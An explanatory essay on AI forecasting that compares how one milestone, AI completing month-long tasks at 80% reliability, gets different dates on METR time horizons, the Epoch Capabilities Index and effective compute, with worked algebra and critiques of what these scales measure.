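# Why the same AI milestone gets different dates on different capability scales

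## Three capability scales and how each one turns a milestone into a date

AI forecasters estimate when AI systems will reach defined levels of ability, called milestones, such as being able to do all the programming at a software company. Nobody can observe a milestone before a system reaches it, so forecasters choose a measurable quantity that has been rising, decide what value of it would amount to the milestone, and estimate when AI systems will reach that value.

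Forecasters commonly use three capability scales: the length of task an AI system can complete, a single score summarising its results on many tests, and the amount of computation used to train it, adjusted for better training methods. A forecaster can express the same milestone on all three and get three dates, sometimes years apart. The differences depend a good deal on what goes into each scale.

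### From a milestone to a date

On every scale, the forecaster first chooses a threshold S*, the value that will count as reaching the milestone. They then project S(t), the value for the best AI system at time t, usually by extending its past growth. The forecast date is the earliest t at which the projection reaches the threshold, or S(t) ≥ S*.

If AI scores 40 on an imaginary scale and gains 10 points a year, a threshold of 70 puts the milestone three years away, and a threshold of 90 puts it five years away. The hard part is justifying the threshold and the projection. A forecaster who is unsure of either can draw many plausible values for both and repeat the calculation, which gives a spread of dates instead of one.

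*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a small research group, starts with an exponential extension of a published graph of task lengths and a guess at what task length would correspond to full automation of coding. Together these give a first date, which the rest of the model adjusts for things like slower growth in computing power.

### Two milestones

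The AI Futures Project cares most about the Automated Coder milestone. Its August 2026 update defines this as an AI for which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses nearly the same wording. The December 2025 model has a more formal definition, in which a present-day AI company replaces all its human coders with the AI. The AI qualifies if the company then moves as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI, while spending no more than 5% of its computing power on running the replacement. Both definitions compare an all-AI coding staff with an all-human one. Neither requires the AI to be good at choosing which experiments to run, a skill the model tracks separately as "research taste".

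These definitions don't give a number on a capability scale, so someone has to choose one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the model, wonders in it whether a task length of one month would be enough or whether the right figure is closer to a hundred years.

A milestone with no such gap is easier to use for calculation. The one used here is an AI system that completes tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, at 80% reliability. The one-month length comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which counts working hours because people cannot work around the clock. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to beat most knowledgeable people at month-long tasks would necessarily exceed human performance at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Their other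 reason was that a new employee takes roughly a month to settle in and become useful, so an AI that could complete month-long tasks could learn the background to a job much as a person does. They used 50% reliability for their one-month milestone. The 80% version is considerably harder to meet because of how the scale works.

### The time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured in the minutes or hours the task takes a skilled human. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, maintains the scale. It is a measure of output, meaning what a system achieves when given a task.

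METR starts with a suite of tasks, which originally numbered 170 and came nearly all from three collections. HCAST has software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems that take people from a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each. The third collection has 66 single-step questions that take seconds. In one of the shortest, people identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes them about three seconds. They take 56 minutes to work out from examples how to convert one data format into another, and eight hours to write custom graphics-processor code that makes a trading simulator run 30 times faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more.

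People then attempt the tasks while being timed, in what METR calls baselines. The first version of the suite drew on more than 800 baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. The participants were skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most were outside contractors, though METR's own staff timed the very short tasks. A task's time rating is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is an average taken on a logarithmic scale. For attempts of one hour and four hours, it is two hours, while the ordinary mean is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues preferred the geometric mean because completion times spread out roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and because it predicts AI performance better than the ordinary mean. They left out failed attempts because many people had failed for reasons that would not apply to an AI, such as giving up early to move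 on to better-paid work. METR relies on estimates where it has no usable human time, which is common for the longest tasks. In the current suite, it has measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks.

METR then connects each AI model to a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run commands and see the results, and has the model attempt every task several times. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR converts the score to pass or fail using a cut-off based on human performance.

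From these results METR fits a curve for each system:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 1/2. The other two quantities, h and α, are the values that bring the curve as close as possible to the observed successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope α determines how quickly the predicted success rate falls as tasks get longer.

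The success rate at which someone quotes a horizon is its reliability level, and the same curve yields a horizon for any level. For 80%, the expression inside σ has to equal log(0.8/0.2), which is log 4. Solving for t gives

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/α)

With natural logarithms and a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A shallower slope widens the gap. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. If that ratio held for longer tasks, a system that could do 167-hour tasks 80% of the time would have a 50% horizon of four to six working months. Omitting the reliability level from a milestone therefore changes the milestone by a large factor. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could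 distort the result.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

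An hour on this scale is an hour of work for a competent person who is new to the task, because METR's participants came to each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a few real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

METR concentrates on publicly released frontier models, the most capable of their time. It has limited capacity and skips some releases, and its page lists no horizon for several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR also warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the 167-hour milestone is about ten times longer than the longest horizon it can now measure well.

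### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks come mainly from software work. A composite index covers a wider range by pooling results from many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score, usually from 0 to 100%. Each one is useful only for a while, because weak models get almost nothing right and, a few years later, every good model gets almost everything right, so the benchmark no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) proposed combining benchmarks on a single scale, so that easy ones cover the early models and hard ones cover the recent models. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, uses this approach for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results come in.

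The central equation looks familiar:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve resembles METR's because both come from item response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, whereas Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from how models score on it. METR can therefore calculate one system's horizon without data from other systems, but an ECI value depends on all the models' results and can shift slightly when new data arrive for other models.

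Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the index. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark separates models of nearly equal ability well, but only over a narrow stretch of the scale.

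In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, models count as capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as difficult if capable models do badly on them. These definitions are circular, but overlapping results make it possible to estimate both capability and difficulty. Suppose an old model was tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a new model was tested on the medium one and a hard one. Their scores on the medium benchmark show how far apart the two models are. The old model's two scores show how much harder the medium benchmark is than the easy one, and the new model's two scores show how much harder the hard benchmark is than the medium one. Both models and all three benchmarks can then be placed on one scale, although no model took both the easy and the hard benchmark.

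With real data, the computer does this for all models and benchmarks at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairings, and this was enough. Epoch AI now uses Bayesian statistics to estimate a range of plausible values for each model, and publishes the average with a 90% interval. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or training compute.

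The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so somebody has to choose both. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves every difference C − D unchanged, and therefore the predicted scores too. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models, much as a degree Celsius is a hundredth of the distance between the freezing and boiling points of water. Because the zero is arbitrary, GPT-5's score being 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

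Epoch AI describes the ECI scale, which has no maximum score, as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

The ECI measures output, like the time horizon, but covers a wider set of systems. Where Epoch AI has not run its own tests, it uses results reported by developers and independent leaderboards. A model qualifies once at least four of its benchmark scores, adjusted to a common range, fall between 10% and 90%. A highly specialised model can get a low ECI even if it is excellent in its own field.

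### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is an input, so someone could know it without seeing the model do anything. It is a flawed guide to ability because training methods improve, and a developer with better methods can get the same ability from fewer operations.

Effective compute corrects for this. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the correction with a graph of capability against training compute. A useful innovation, such as better filtering of the training data, shifts the whole curve to the left, since a model now reaches each level of capability with less compute. The size of the shift, as a factor, is the gain in compute efficiency. Multiplying by that factor gives

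effective compute = training compute × A

where A is the algorithmic multiplier, equal to 1 for whatever methods the forecaster picks as the reference. Say a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations, using methods that need only a third as many operations as the reference methods do. Then A is 3 and the model's effective compute is 3 × 10^26. Someone using the reference methods would have needed that many operations to match it. Models with equal effective compute are meant to be equally capable, however much of it came from hardware and however much from cleverness.

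The unit of effective compute is one operation under the reference methods, though forecasters usually count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Effective compute is mainly an input scale because it includes training compute. It isn't purely an input scale, because its multiplier depends on a measure of capability. The AI Futures Project notes that without such a measure, nobody can say how much compute it takes to reach "equal capability".

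No single organization maintains the effective compute scale. Epoch AI compiles figures on the compute behind notable models, and forecasting teams supply their own multiplier, A, often with a theory of how it grows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for instance, ties the growth of A to the compute that developers devote to research on algorithms. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls the same multiplier software efficiency and projects the leading AI company's effective compute as a continuous path over time. Much of the attraction for forecasters is that they can extend such a path to models that do not exist yet, using their expectations for chip production, investment and energy supply.

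Effective compute has no obvious threshold. Nobody can tell from a number of operations alone whether a model trained with that many could replace a coding staff. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors took its threshold from an estimate of the compute needed to train a human brain. The AI Futures model derives its threshold from another scale, time horizon. It projects how time horizons lengthen as effective compute grows, and sets the threshold at the effective compute where the horizon reaches the length an Automated Coder is estimated to need.

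A conversion curve turns a value on one capability scale into a value on another. The milestone of 167 hours at 80% reliability is already a value on the time-horizon scale, so a forecaster can date it there without a conversion curve. To date it with the ECI or effective compute, the forecaster must first convert it into index points or operations, and any error in the conversion curve moves the date just as an error in the projection does.

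## When two scales must give the same date, and the ways they can differ

Suppose the best AI system stands at x0 on some scale today, date t0, and that the scale rises by the same amount g every year. If the milestone threshold is θ, the milestone arrives at

T = t0 + (θ − x0)/g

The fraction is the distance left divided by the speed. ECI forecasts fit this form directly, with distance in points and speed in points per year. Time horizons have grown by repeated doubling, not by a fixed number of hours a year, so forecasters measure the distance in doublings, using the base-2 logarithm of the horizon. They also measure effective compute on a logarithmic scale, in orders of magnitude.

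An invented system with an 80% horizon of 2.6 hours needs six doublings to reach the 167-hour milestone (2.6 × 2^6 is about 167), which takes two years at three doublings a year. If each doubling goes with a gain of five points on a composite index, and the index rises 15 points a year, then the index threshold is 30 points away and the index forecast is also two years. Five points per doubling is roughly the rate Epoch AI saw between the ECI and METR's time horizons when it launched the ECI.

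The formula also shows how much an error matters. If the forecaster sets the threshold too high by δθ, the date comes out too late by

δT = δθ/g

At 15 points a year, a five-point error moves the date by four months. At three doublings a year, a horizon threshold that is ten times too long adds 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months. Kokotajlo's two candidates for the task length that full automation of coding requires, one month and a hundred years, differ by a factor of 1,200, or a little over ten doublings, which take about 3.4 years at this pace. Disagreements about thresholds change the date more when growth is slower. At one doubling a year, the same range would cover ten years.

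An error in the present value x0 has an effect of the same size in the opposite direction. The effect of an error in the growth rate, however, grows with the length of the wait. If growth turns out 10% slower than the forecaster assumed, every wait becomes 11% longer, which adds under three months to a two-year forecast and more than a year to a ten-year one.

### Conditions for agreement

Let x and y be two scales, and let f be the conversion curve between them, so that y = f(x). Assume that f always rises, meaning that a more capable system scores higher on both. The two scales then give the same date if

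- the thresholds correspond: θy = f(θx)
- the projected paths correspond: y(t) = f(x(t)) at every date t.

Because f always rises, x(t) ≥ θx exactly when f(x(t)) ≥ f(θx), which is the same as y(t) ≥ θy. Both projections therefore cross their thresholds at the same moment.

The function f does not have to be a straight line. The logarithm that converts hours to doublings is strongly curved, but a forecaster who draws an exponential in hours gets the same date as one who draws the same path as a straight line in doublings.

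The dates can differ when each forecaster extends a straight line on their own scale. If x rises at a steady rate gx, then y rises at the rate f′(x) × gx, where f′(x) is the slope of the conversion curve at x. That rate is constant only where the curve is straight. So two straight-line projections can both be right only if the conversion curve is straight all the way from today's value to the threshold.

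The invented system gives an extreme case. Its horizon is 2.6 hours and doubles every four months, so it is currently growing by about 5.4 hours a year. Extending that rate as a straight line in hours would put the 167-hour milestone 30 years away instead of two. No serious forecaster does this, because the past data plainly don't follow a straight line in hours, but a gentle bend is much harder to rule out.

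Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion curve with no bend in it. On their original capability scale, where C is a model's capability, they got

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

Every doubling of the horizon then corresponds to an increase of log(2)/3.69, or about 0.19 capability units, whatever the starting point. Anyone who trusts this curve up to the milestone should get the same date from both scales. If the dates differ, their thresholds, starting values or growth rates don't match.

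### Where a gap comes from

Some algebra separates the causes. Let D = θx − x0 be the distance left on scale x, and let b be the present exchange rate, the number of units of y that the next unit of x costs. If both forecasters extend straight lines, the gap between their dates is exactly

Ty − Tx = (εθ − ε0 + κ)/gy + D(b/gy − 1/gx)

where

- εθ = θy − f(θx) is the mismatch between the thresholds
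- ε0 = y0 − f(x0) is the mismatch between the present values
- κ = f(θx) − f(x0) − bD is the extra distance that comes from a bend in the conversion curve.

The last term of the equation is the mismatch between the growth rates. In the example, x counts doublings, y counts index points, D is 6, b is 5, gx is 3 and gy is 15. All the mismatches are zero and so is the gap.

**Thresholds.** If the index forecaster sets the threshold six points too high, the index date will be 6/15 of a year, or about five months, too late. This error is easy to make because people think about thresholds differently on each scale. A forecaster can at least argue about whether a month-long task is long enough. For index values, Ho and colleagues suggest thinking in jumps the size of the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but they concede that it is unclear which tasks a system two such jumps ahead could do.

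The two dates can differ if the scales disagree about how capable today's best model is. Models have different strengths, so they scatter around any curve that converts one scale to the other. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and fell short of them on GeoBench, which involves images. METR's tasks are mostly software, so a model with that profile should have a longer time horizon than its index value suggests. If the index puts today's leader three points below where its horizon would put it, and the index rises 15 points a year, the index date comes out about ten weeks later. The dates can also differ if the two forecasters start from different models, which is a real risk when METR has not measured every new release.

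**Growth rates.** Suppose the horizon forecaster fits a trend to recent models only and gets four doublings a year, while the index forecaster still expects 15 points a year. The horizon date is now 1.5 years away, and the index date is still two years away. At five points per doubling, 15 points a year is three doublings a year, not four, so either at least one of the three numbers is wrong or the forecasters expect the exchange rate to change.

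Forecasters often disagree about what drives progress. Extending a trend in calendar time assumes that everything behind it will continue at its recent pace, while a forecaster who works from inputs can assume a different pace. Ho and colleagues relate capability to training compute by C = k log F + b, where F is training compute and their b, unlike the exchange rate above, rises as algorithms improve. In this equation, slower growth in compute means slower growth in capability. They warn that their own extrapolation leaves out the drivers of the trend, and that progress could slow if compute growth slows or speed up if AI helps with AI research.

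Suppose half of the 15 points a year comes from growing compute and half from better algorithms, and one forecaster expects compute growth to halve after a year. On that forecast, the index gains 15 points in the first year and 11.25 a year after that, so it takes two years and four months to gain 30 points. The calendar forecaster still predicts two years. They agree on the scale, the threshold, the present value and the past trend, and disagree only about how fast compute will grow, so using the same scale for both forecasts would not remove the four-month gap.

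### A bent conversion curve

The wait changes if the number of index points per doubling varies while everything else in the example stays fixed. If the first doubling still takes five index points but each later one takes 10% more than the last, the six doublings take 5, 5.5, 6.1, 6.7, 7.3 and 8.1 points. The total is 38.6 points instead of 30, and the wait grows from two years to about 2.6. If each doubling takes 10% fewer points than the last, the total is 23.4 points and the wait is about 1.6 years.

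| Cost of each further doubling | Points for 6 doublings | Years | Points for 12 doublings | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 30.0 | 2.0 | 60.0 | 4.0 |
| 10% more | 38.6 | 2.6 | 106.9 | 7.1 |
| 10% less | 23.4 | 1.6 | 35.9 | 2.4 |

If each doubling takes 10% more or 10% fewer points than the last, the possible dates span one year after six doublings and nearly five years after twelve. The dates of distant milestones therefore depend much more on the shape of the curve than those of near ones do. In the downward case, all future doublings together take only 50 points, so the horizon would grow without bound within three years and four months. The AI Futures model has a parameter for whether successive doublings get easier or harder.

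These waits assume that the index keeps rising steadily. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months instead, the milestone is two years away whatever the conversion curve looks like, and the index has to change pace. In the 10%-more case, it would gain 16.6 points in the first year and 22 in the second. A forecaster who knew the conversion curve perfectly could tell that the two straight-line trends can't both continue, but not which one will change.

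Past data may not settle it either. If the number of points needed per doubling had been rising by 10% with each doubling all along, the last three doublings would have taken 12.4 points, compared with 15 at a constant rate. Ordinary scatter between models could hide that 2.6-point difference, though the same 10% rise continued over twelve future doublings adds three years to the date.

### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

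Forecasters who extend a straight line usually assume, at least loosely, that it represents steady progress. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI can support that assumption. He wrote the essay as a contractor with the research organisation Forethought.

Progress can only be called steady on an interval scale, where one unit is the same amount of difference everywhere. Lewis thinks AI measures reliably rank models but do not reliably measure the gaps between them. He distinguishes between the score, the ability the test measures, and what people care about. Loose connections between these are enough to preserve order. Someone who beats a classmate on a maths test is probably better at maths, even if the test is mediocre. Preserving the size of gaps requires connections nearly as strict as a law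 of nature, and a score of six out of ten does not mean someone is 50% better at maths than a person who got four.

Lewis argues that the sizes on the ECI come from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes between capability and benchmark score. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that curve makes a rise from 27% to 50% worth one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% worth two. Another curve would give different sizes, and they would be hard to tell apart from the data. He cites a comparison from Ho and colleagues in which the S-shaped curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% explained 86.8%.

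He calls this problem relatively minor, since ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' plain ranking and any sensible curve would give the same broad picture. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models' capabilities, not the size of the gaps between them. Progress could then be slowing or speeding up while changes in the benchmarks keep the index on a straight line. Lewis also suspects that this kind of artefact explains the 2024 bend in both the ECI and time horizons.

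Time horizons have proper units and a true zero, but Lewis objects that the time people need for a task seems to rise exponentially with its difficulty. A child who has not learned the times tables may take many times longer than an adult to do a multiplication, without the adult being that many times more able. If so, horizons would grow exponentially even if ability rose linearly. In METR's data, a model's horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of tasks it completes.

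Lewis's most striking example compares two successive Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute step between them would be a bigger advance than all progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Lewis concedes that the example may be unfair, because Opus 4.6 was somewhat above trend, measurements at that length are uncertain, and on the 80% horizon the step is only 40% as large as everything before it. But the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 also exceeds everything before it, at both reliability levels. Any exponential behaves this way, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth combined.

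The example works well against treating hours as units of capability, but much less well against forecasts of dates. In doublings, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is about 1.3, compared with about 14 from a one-second horizon to Opus 4.5, and that comparison doesn't look absurd. More importantly, a date requires only that a system reaches a certain value, which depends only on the order of values. Relabelling the axis moves the threshold and the path together, so the date stays the same. Lewis's argument does remove one reason for extending the line. If the units have no fixed meaning, a forecaster can't say that the trend will stay straight on this scale because progress is steady. They need a record of the trend lasting, or an account of what drives it.

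Lewis makes a related point about forecasts that set a threshold and extend a trend to it. He doesn't object to the procedure, but notes that it depends entirely on the claim that reaching the threshold really amounts to the outcome. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* (2025) questions whether human time can support that claim. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, and it is hard to see how Amundsen's task was three-fifths as difficult. The example challenges whether human time can rank tasks by difficulty, as well as whether it can measure how much their difficulty differs, at least across different kinds of work. One reply defends the horizon trend as an observed regularity that needs no theory behind it, like the laws relating compute to prediction error. This supports the projected path better than the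 threshold, since a trend can be perfectly regular without 167 hours marking anything important.

### Replies to the argument

Lewis's argument conflicts with Epoch AI's description of the ECI as linear, with equal steps being equally impressive. The index is linear in the precise sense that, if its equation is right, a gain of ten points multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever the model starts. For WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, the factor is e^0.8, or about 2.2. For ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it is about 8.2.

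"Impressive" is a stronger claim, and the evidence for it is poor. In a passage Lewis quotes, Ho and colleagues estimated that models may have improved twice as much between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people had found the later step less impressive. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made that step seem smaller, or that sparse data had made the estimates for older models unreliable. Lewis thinks the estimated sizes of the steps are just products of the modelling. Impressions are weak evidence too, so the comparison neither refutes Epoch AI nor supports the idea that equal gains are equally impressive. Even if the ECI is linear in its own terms, Epoch AI does not claim that economic or scientific progress is linear in it, so a forecaster dating an economic or scientific milestone still needs a conversion curve.

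Several commenters thought that Lewis had overstated the contrast between ECI's linear growth and the horizon's exponential growth. One on the Effective Altruism Forum was fairly sure that the two express the same thing in different units. Another, on the LessWrong copy of the essay, compared horizons to the strengths behind chess ratings. In the Bradley–Terry model, a player with twice the strength has twice the odds of winning against any opponent, and ratings are logarithms of these strengths. The commenter argued that the horizon's growth also becomes linear when you take its logarithm.

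Both are right that a logarithm creates no disagreement about dates, and Lewis himself says the two graphs are essentially the same picture with a transformed axis. He replied on LessWrong that a convenient way to draw the data doesn't settle whether capability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm. We can date a milestone without settling that, but we need to know whether the logarithm of the horizon will keep a linear relationship with the index up to the threshold. The choice of units doesn't affect whether it will.

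Another LessWrong reply argued that agreement between the measures is partial evidence that they capture something real, citing a correlation of 0.85 between the ECI and time horizons. Lewis accepted the point. The figure in Ho and colleagues' paper is actually an R² of 0.85, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92. High correlation is good evidence that the scales put models in a similar order, but it is a weak test for a bend, because two quantities can correlate very closely even when one curves gently against the other. Lewis's own figure of 0.97 between ECI values and their ranks is an example, since ranks contain no information about the size of the gaps.

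The best reply to Lewis's essay was made before it was written, in a comment on Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*. Vaintrob had argued that ordinary benchmarks can rank models and track milestones but give no basis for extending trend lines. She was less worried about time horizons, because they estimate a quantity that exists outside the test. The commenter asked her for a counterexample to the rule that if an axis has been warped to make the trend so far a straight line, we should expect the line to stay straight. This defends extrapolation without claiming that the units mean anything, since a scale can be useful because trends on it have lasted.

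The rule has trouble with the case that produces two dates, where the ECI and the logarithm of the horizon both look straight so far but the true relation between them bends slightly. Following the rule means extending both lines, but they can't both stay straight. Natural units don't solve this. Lewis suggests that economic measures such as revenue are the least bad summary of AI progress, since money has an obvious meaning. A commenter agreed that revenue is a good number, but noted that if the trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

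Lewis uses the thermometer as a model for how the problem might be resolved. Mercury and alcohol do not expand perfectly evenly as they warm, so thermometers made with them disagree systematically between the points where people calibrated them to agree. Physicists developed a better scale by going back and forth between theory and measurement. He thinks the problem is harder for AI, because its measures differ in basic form, one linear and another exponential, and because it has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water.

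The first of these differences matters less than he suggests, because taking a logarithm removes it. The lack of fixed points is more serious for forecasting, because no AI system has yet reached the distant milestones at which forecasters could check their conversion curves. One commenter on the essay doubted that even temperature has a uniquely correct scale. A physicist cooling a quantum computer finds it far harder to remove one degree near absolute zero than one degree at room temperature. The commenter wrote that engineers manage anyway by building models that predict the outcome they need from quantities they can measure, and by repeatedly checking whether those models still work.

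## One milestone dated by extending the trend on each scale

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. It was the last model added before METR enlarged its task suite in November. Its 80% time horizon was about 3.1 hours. The milestone of 167 hours at 80% reliability is 54 times as long, so reaching it from there would take about 5.75 doublings (log2(54)).

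On the time-horizon scale, a forecaster only needs to know how long a doubling takes. The other two scales also need a conversion rate.

### Dates from the time horizon

When METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 in January, it estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the full record since 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for models released since 2024. Most later estimates are about four months, as is the one in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

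With a doubling time of 89 days, 5.75 doublings take 512 days, which puts the milestone in October 2027. With a doubling time of four months, they take 23 months, which puts it in April 2028. A doubling time of 131 days gives the end of May 2028, and one of 196 days gives June 2029. The first and last dates are 20 months apart, although both forecasts use the same scale, starting model and threshold. The whole gap comes from the fitting window, the period whose models the forecaster uses to estimate the trend.

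The period used to fit the trend matters because growth sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the January release, estimates growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. A line fitted to the whole record averages the slow years with the fast ones, so it describes recent models less well than a line fitted only to them. But the recent line rests on about two years of releases, and one unusually strong model near the end can make it steeper.

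The essay's author expects the slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, makes up a sizeable share of developers' compute spending. Developers can multiply a small item in the budget much faster than the whole budget. If the 89-day pace lasted until the end of 2026 and the 196-day pace then took over, AI systems would complete 2.7 of the doublings by then and need another 20 months for the rest. They would reach the milestone in August 2028, a date that neither window gives by itself.

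The starting value is a smaller source of error. The technology writer Ramez Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). Starting from four hours instead of 3.1 removes about a third of a doubling, which moves the date about six weeks earlier if the horizon doubles every four months.

### Using a 50% trend for an 80% horizon

The dates above assume that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, because METR's three doubling times describe 50% horizons and the milestone is at 80%. METR says the two trends are very similar, and a rough check supports this. METR put GPT-4's 80% horizon at about 37 seconds. Growing from there to 3.1 hours takes 8.2 doublings, and the two models came out about three years apart, so the 80% horizon doubled roughly every four and a half months. At that pace, the milestone arrives in summer 2028.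 Two models are too few to distinguish a doubling time of four months from one of five, but 89 days looks too short for the 80% horizon over the whole period.

Confusing the 50% and 80% reliability levels shifts the date more than any likely difference between their trends. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, so a working month at 50% reliability would be at most 3.4 doublings away. At four months per doubling, it would arrive by June 2027, about ten months before the same milestone at 80%.

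The mistake is easy to make with published estimates. Naam reproduces a chart in which Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam also says that index-based estimates at 80% success are 33 times the task length OpenAI reports from its own work, which he puts at 16 minutes after an adjustment. That makes the 80% estimate about nine hours. Todd's estimate is about four times as long, so it is probably for 50% success. A forecaster who mistook it for an 80% horizon would date the milestone about eight months too early.

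### Dates from the index

In Epoch AI's data up to December 2025, the best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. When it launched the index, it equated a five-point gain with one doubling of the time horizon, and Naam gives the same figure for 80% horizons. On that conversion, 5.75 doublings equal about 29 points. The milestone then arrives in April 2028 at 15 points a year, or in late May at 14.

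The first of these dates has to fall in the same month as the four-month forecast. At five points per doubling, fifteen points a year is three doublings a year, or one every four months. The index forecast also takes its threshold and starting point from the time-horizon scale, because nobody has an independent reason to think that 29 more points would let an AI do a month's work. The agreement shows that the two trends have moved together so far, but it isn't independent evidence for the date.

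Borrowing the starting point could have introduced an error if Mythos Preview were much better at METR's tasks than at other things, because the index would then have had to rise further than the model's horizon suggested. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus cites an earlier graph by Naam in which the model is not far off the ECI trend, so this error is probably small.

The conversion rate affects the date more. At 14.5 points a year, each extra point per doubling delays the milestone by nearly five months. With four points per doubling, the date is December 2027, and with six it is September 2028.

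On this scale too, the date depends on how much past data the forecaster uses to fit the trend. Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which puts the earlier rate at about eight points a year. If progress returned to that rate, the 29 points would take more than three and a half years, and the milestone would come at the end of 2029.

Some recent evidence points to a much faster rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on a METR investigation of AI research inside Anthropic, published in November 2026. METR estimated that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. If those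 points are the same size as Epoch AI's, the trend would reach the milestone only one year after May 2026.

That date is for one company's models on its own index, and some of the models are unreleased. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with competitors, which would raise Anthropic's growth rate but not that of the best model overall. Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year covers all developers and shows no doubling of the pace. Unreleased models also complicate the comparison, since a company could reach the milestone months before the public could use or test the model.

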